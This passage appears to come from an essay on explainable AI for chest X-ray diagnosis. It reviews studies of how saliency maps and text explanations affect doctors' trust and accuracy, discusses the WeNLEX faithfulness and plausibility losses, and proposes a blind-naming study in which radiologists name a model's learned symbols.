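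Still, the result doesn't show that the examples helped, because no group made predictions without them and the saliency maps revealed much of the answer. Each map displayed AlbuNet's probabilities for the pixels, which are the numbers its final step uses. Someone who saw a large bright patch could guess "present" without learning anything from the examples. The maps are faithful to that final step, but they show where AlbuNet detected a pneumothorax without showing why.

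In two more rounds, participants saw the AI's answer and decided whether to certify the AI for similar images. They certified it in 46 of the 64 cases where its answer was right and 25 of the 64 where it was wrong. Adding the four examples to the saliency map made no reliable difference. In 16 of the 25 mistaken certifications, participants said the AI's answer was right.

Six of the eight participants also reported whether they agreed with each diagnosis. In 96 decisions, they certified the AI three times when they disagreed with it and refused to certify it five times when they agreed. Their approval therefore mostly reflected whether the AI's diagnosis matched their own.

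### Advice that is sometimes wrong

The largest of these studies, *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), measured whether explanations improve doctors' decisions. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialists. Each assessed 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant answered whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right 70% of the time.

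The participants got 20 cases with no explanation, 20 with a saliency map, 20 with a sentence or two of text, and 20 with both. They believed four different AIs had made the suggestions, but all of them came from the same classifier. A language network generated the text from the image features and the suggested finding, in a style learned from radiology reports.

Three radiologists had rated each explanation's correctness from 1 to 7. If the AI was wrong, they rated how well the explanation identified features that would be relevant to the AI's suggestion. An explanation could therefore score well by citing real signs in support of a wrong diagnosis. Kayser and colleagues stress that this kind of correctness differs from both faithfulness and plausibility, and they didn't measure whether the text matched the classifier's reasons.

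| Explanation | Average preference rank (1 = best) | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 42.8 |
| Text and saliency map | 2.05 | 43.1 |
| None | 2.98 | 36.0 |
| Saliency map | 3.11 | 39.6 |

Participants preferred text and thought the AI with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text. But the participants' own overall accuracy did not differ significantly across the four conditions.

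The differences appeared when the researchers separated good advice from bad. When the AI was wrong, participants given only text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those given text and a map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those given only a map. Text did the most harm when it was fairly correct but the AI's suggestion was wrong. In those cases, participants agreed with the AI 10.1 points more often than they did without an explanation. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, text led to better decisions than the other formats because participants followed the AI anyway.

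Text and maps together worked best when good advice came with a good explanation or bad advice with a bad one. In those cases, participants were 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation. This benefit remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, though some of the other results did not. It is hard to use in practice because a doctor who knew whether the advice was good wouldn't need the explanation.

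Kayser's thesis, *Language as interface to medical image representation learning*, summarises the study as showing that doctors rely too much on text and so make more diagnostic errors. The paper supports this for cases where the AI was wrong, but not for all cases combined.

Other studies are more encouraging. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports that explainable AI improved performance overall. In one of its experiments, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in which radiologists made 2,020 assessments with advice from language models. They conclude that, in this setting, an explanation of the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped doctors find and correct the model's errors. So text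 doesn't always make doctors too trusting, perhaps because an argument gives them more to check than a short description of the image does.

An explanation can help a doctor correct an error even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer, because the doctor only needs to notice something wrong in the text. Better decisions are a good reason to use an explanation, but they aren't evidence that it is faithful.

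### WeNLEX: separate scores for faithfulness and plausibility

In *WeNLEX*, Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026) object to training a network to write explanations by copying what radiologists wrote. They argue that this produces plausible text that reflects the radiologists' reasons, not the model's. Their own system, also for chest X-rays, writes one sentence for each diagnosis a classifier suggests, and they train it for faithfulness and plausibility separately.

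For faithfulness, a network turns each explanation into an artificial image, which then goes through the classifier. If the X-ray $x$ has $K$ suggested diagnoses, the loss is the distance

$$\Big\lVert\, \phi(x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi\big(G(e_k)\big) \Big\rVert$$

where $\phi$ gives the classifier's activations at one layer, $e_k$ is the explanation of diagnosis $k$, and $G$ is the network that makes the images. A second loss requires each artificial image to lead the classifier back to the original diagnosis. The idea resembles a natural language autoencoder, with an extra trip through an image.

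To train for plausibility, the system needs only five explanations from radiology reports for each diagnosis. The loss adds the average similarity among the generated explanations to the average similarity among those from the reports, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two groups. If both groups have an internal similarity of 0.8 and the similarity between them is 0.5, the loss is 0.6. If the similarity between them is also 0.8, the loss is 0. Reducing the loss makes the generated explanations resemble what radiologists write about that diagnosis in general, though not necessarily about this patient.

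In the formula, $e_k$ is a list of 768 numbers. The system converts it to words only after training, so the artificial image never depends on the words. The numbers can contain information about the image that the sentence lacks, much as the hidden state could in the tumour model. The converter reproduces ordinary medical sentences well, which limits this loss of information but doesn't rule it out.

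To evaluate the finished sentences, Rio-Torto and colleagues used four main scores:

- **Evidence match:** a program extracts the signs that the sentence mentions, such as a lung opacity, and compares them with the signs that the classifier predicted.
- **Flips:** CheXagent, a model trained on chest X-rays and text, finds the region that the sentence refers to. The researchers cover this region and count how often the classifier changes its answer.
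- **Guessing:** CheXagent takes the place of a human reader and judges from the sentence alone whether the diagnosis is present.
- **Plausibility:** a program measures how similar the sentence is to the one from the radiology report, but only if the classifier got both the diagnosis and the signs right.

| Training | Evidence match | Flips | Guessing | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying radiologists' sentences | 10.4 | 97.6% | 90.0% | 48.0 |
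| Plausibility loss only | 7.6 | 92.0% | 86.9% | 50.4 |
| With the activation loss added | 9.3 | 92.5% | 77.8% | 47.5 |
| With both faithfulness losses | 9.4 | 91.5% | 90.5% | 47.4 |
| Both losses, classifier trained too | 10.6 | 95.7% | 91.2% | 45.4 |

Adding the activation loss raised the evidence match and lowered plausibility, so it was worth measuring them separately. But the scores are weak evidence that the explanations are faithful. The system that copies radiologists has the highest flip rate, even though Rio-Torto and colleagues consider it unfaithful. Its classifier was trained differently, so the comparison isn't exact. The paper also doesn't report how often the classifier changes its answer when a random region of the same size is covered. If that happened 90% of the time, a flip rate of 92% would be little evidence of faithfulness.

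The evidence match is only about 10 out of 100, and even a high score would be hard to interpret. The sentence writer receives the classifier's predicted signs as input, so it can repeat them whether or not they led to the diagnosis. The researchers say they can't tell which sign led to which diagnosis. The guessing score is also hard to interpret, because a reader can guess correctly from a sentence that names the diagnosis but gives no reason for it.

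In one example from a version for lay readers, "basilar opacity" became "widened areas", which is a different claim. With this version, CheXagent's guesses fell from 90.5% to 64.4% correct, but the flip rate stayed at 91.4%. Rio-Torto and colleagues suggest that the simplified sentences still gave the location clearly enough for CheXagent to find the right region. If so, the flip test checks the location a sentence gives, not the finding it describes there.

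"Plausible" here means similar to existing reports. No doctors rated the explanations, and similarity is only a rough substitute for asking a radiologist whether a sentence is convincing.

### What doctors can and can't judge

A doctor who rates an explanation compares the text with the image and with medical knowledge. The model's computation isn't part of the comparison. Suppose classifier A detects fractures from the break in the bone and classifier B from traces of the scanner, and both answer "fracture" for the same 30 X-rays. If the accompanying sentences are also the same, the doctors see exactly the same material in both cases. A high rating $r$ is then equally likely for either classifier:

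$$\frac{P(r\mid A)}{P(r\mid B)} = 1$$

The rating therefore can't change anyone's estimate of which classifier they are dealing with. More doctors, or more experienced ones, wouldn't help.

A doctor's approval can even be a sign that an explanation is unfaithful. If B makes a mistake because of the scanner, a faithful explanation would mention the scanner, and a doctor would reject it. A convincing medical reason for a wrong answer should make us suspicious, unless the model made the sort of mistake a doctor might make. Kayser and colleagues' participants were especially likely to accept such reasons.

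The usual argument for consulting experts is that they notice things automatic tests don't, and it has some merit. An intervention can show that a symbol changes with the scanner used, but someone has to know that the scanner is no reason to diagnose a fracture. Participants in Folke and colleagues' study who refused to certify the AI gave as one reason that it had done badly on lungs with earlier surgery, even though it was right about the case in front of them. An engineer might not have thought to test such cases separately. Incoherent explanations can also be useful. When Kayser and colleagues' participants rightly disagreed with the AI, they found saliency maps more helpful the less correct the maps were.

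Experts can also show that a gloss is wrong. If a symbol supposedly means "fluid" but radiologists find no fluid in half of the images for which the model sends it, the gloss is wrong, however the model works internally. Finding fluid in all of them wouldn't confirm the gloss, because the model may be responding to something else in the images. Experts also have to be careful not to reject an explanation just because it would be a bad reason for a diagnosis. The model may, for example, have made the diagnosis because the scanner was portable.

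### A blind-naming study

These strengths suggest a study for learned symbols, such as the five in the chest X-ray model. It would need many more images than the 234 in that model's test set, and it could run like this:

1. For each symbol, collect X-rays that produced it and X-rays that produced another symbol with the same diagnosis. This stops radiologists from succeeding just by diagnosing the patient.
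2. Have several radiologists work separately. Each sees the two groups, without the symbols' numbers or anyone else's suggestions, and writes a name for the difference along with a rule for applying it.
3. Give each name to other radiologists, who use it to sort new X-rays from different patients into those that should have the symbol and those that shouldn't.
4. Repeat everything with shuffled symbols, which a program has reassigned at random among X-rays with the same diagnosis. Nobody who names or sorts images knows which symbols are real.

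The sorting makes names comparable even if their wording differs. If "small effusion" and "blunted corner of the lung" lead to nearly the same sorting, the two radiologists probably noticed the same thing. Raw agreement can mislead when most answers are "no", so the usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two people each assign the symbol to 20% of the images and agree on 84% of all the images. By chance they would agree on $0.2^2 + 0.8^2 = 68\%$, so kappa is $0.16/0.32 = 0.5$. That would be respectable, since the three radiologists who prepared Kayser and colleagues' cases reached a kappa of only 0.45 to 0.50 on whether ordinary findings were present.

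Radiologists could agree with each other and still be wrong about the symbol, so how often their sorting matches the model's symbols matters more than how often they agree. If half of 100 new images have the symbol, someone who guesses has about a 4% chance of getting 59 or more right.

The shuffled symbols show how easily people find meaning in random groups of images. Radiologists will probably name some of them, and may be as confident in those names as in the names they give real symbols. If so, their confidence is no evidence that the names for real symbols are right, and only the sorting of new images can test those names.

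A pilot study wouldn't need doctors if it used symbols that describe photographs of faces. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) describes agents that communicate about such photographs. It interprets 38 of their symbols by how often they occur with labelled attributes, and shows example photographs for three of them. According to the paper, the symbols may also encode background colour, head orientation or lighting, which almost anyone could name.

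Even a name that passes this study could be wrong, as "fever" would be for symbol 7 in the invented hospital. So the radiologists should also list other possible causes of each symbol, such as the scanner, the patient's position or a tube in the chest. The researchers could then test the name on X-rays in which the named feature and these other causes occur separately, or edit the images to separate them.

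The study also covers only the link from image to symbol. To explain a diagnosis, radiologists would have to compare symbols that lead to different diagnoses, whereas 20 and 85 lead to the same one. The easiest name to find would then be "effusion", which is itself a diagnosis. To check for a label code, in which each symbol just stands for a diagnosis, researchers could have the radiologists diagnose each X-ray first, as Folke and colleagues did, and measure whether a name predicts the symbol better than their diagnosis does.
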